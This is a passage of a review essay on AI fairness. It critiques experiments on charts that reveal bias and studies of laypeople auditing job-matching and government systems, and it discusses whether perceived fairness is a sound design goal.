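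If a participant judges m candidates of each race and is right with probability p, chance alone produces an average accuracy gap of roughly 0.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/m). With p = 0.6, the gap is 28 percentage points for the 8 decisions, 20 for the 16 and 14 for the 32. The accuracy gaps the researchers found were no larger than this in any condition. They write that they simulated the design beforehand and that the unequal numbers made no significant difference, but that is hard to reconcile with this calculation. Chance would also explain why the gap between men and women shrank, although the chart concerned only ethnicity.

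Repeating the experiment with the same number of decisions in each condition would show whether the chart works. The unequal numbers don't affect the results on agreement and ease of use. Nobody rated the AI's fairness, so the experiment measures what people did and can't show whether seeing the bias made the system seem less fair.

### Ordinary people as auditors

Laypeople can find bias when they see results broken down by group. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, gave 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers a dashboard for checking a system that suggests job vacancies. The researchers had built biases into the data on 10,000 invented candidates. The dashboard showed four measures for each group, such as how often the system suggested a vacancy and how often its decision would change if a candidate's sex were different.

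Most participants correctly named the most disadvantaged group, but they may have needed only to read the dashboard's home page, which listed the three worst-off groups. Their median score on a test of how the dashboard worked was only 40% before the tasks and 43% afterwards. Their confidence in their understanding was related to how familiar they already were with measures like those on the dashboard, not to their test scores.

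That may be enough to raise an alarm, but the dashboard also let users decide how much each measure counted towards an overall fairness score. Changing these weights changes the score without changing the system, so a user who doesn't understand the measures could make a biased system look better by accident, and a company could do so on purpose.

In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked whether people can foresee who might be harmed. The 110 participants first watched a short video on AI bias, answered two questions about it correctly, and saw an example review by a fictional social worker. Each participant then reviewed descriptions of up to three of 13 government systems, which included tools for allocating housing and detecting immigration fraud.

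The researchers compared the answers with their own list of the groups at risk. In 81.5% of cases, participants named at least one group on the list, but on average they found only about 52% of the listed groups. They spotted risks related to race and national origin at least 86% of the times these were on the list, but did so less often for gender (50%), age (43%) and parental status (29%). Participants named a listed group in every review of the housing tool, but in only 30% of the reviews of a tool for evaluating educational content.

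Naming one listed group is a fairly easy test, since people who tick many boxes will probably get one right. The researchers also relied on their own opinion to decide which answers were correct. If only participants named a group, it counted as a false alarm, although one of the main reasons to ask the public is to learn what experts miss. Participants read descriptions rather than results, so the study measured what they thought might go wrong, not whether they could detect actual discrimination.

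### Should designers aim for perceived fairness?

Lindermayr and colleagues argue that designers should treat people's experience of fairness as a main goal, alongside passing formal tests. If the people a system affects consider it illegitimate, they may refuse to use it or accept its decisions, however well it does in an audit. They may also know things that an auditor doesn't. Jackson and colleagues note that ordinary users have found serious flaws in search engines, review sites and translation tools already in use. An auditor can compare only the groups recorded in the data, but someone applying to a bank may know that its form has no space to explain a stay in hospital.

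The main objection is that a bank can raise its fairness ratings without treating anyone better. Ratings depend heavily on people's own results, AI looks fairer next to a flawed human, and some people blame themselves for a bad result. The experiments on highlighted words and irrelevant charts also show that presentation can change ratings while the decisions stay the same. Adding a chart is much cheaper than retraining a model, so a manager whose bonus depends on perceived fairness has an incentive to add a chart instead. Lindermayr and colleagues also expect that accepting a system may in turn make it seem fairer. If so, people could come to see a biased system as fair partly because they have got used to it.

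An organisation could get the informed judgements that their framework requires by convening a panel of applicants, explaining the system to them and giving them time to ask questions. But the law graduates' model shows that accurate information can mislead, so someone other than the bank would have to choose what the panel sees. The organisers could first test the panel by showing it several systems whose bias they already know. If the panel can't tell the biased systems from the others, its approval of the bank's system is weak evidence that the system is fair.

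Community audits could work with statistical tests in a similar way. Residents would suggest groups and situations to check, an auditor would measure the error rates, and the residents would then judge whether any remaining gap was acceptable. Each method would catch some problems the other misses. Participants in the study by Jackson and colleagues often overlooked parents, a group that a routine statistical test would cover if the data recorded who was a parent. Residents might notice that people paid in cash are missing from the data. Combining the methods this way is plausible but untested, since that study included no statistical audit. Researchers could test it by planting known biases in a system and comparing how many of them residents find alone, auditors find alone, and the two groups find together.

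Ratings also deserve more weight for some kinds of fairness than for others. If applicants say that a letter was disrespectful or impossible to understand, the bank has good evidence that it needs a better letter. Their ratings are much weaker evidence of whether the system makes more errors for some groups than for others. A bank could therefore use ratings to improve how it treats and informs applicants, and set limits on unequal errors that apply however highly applicants rate the system.
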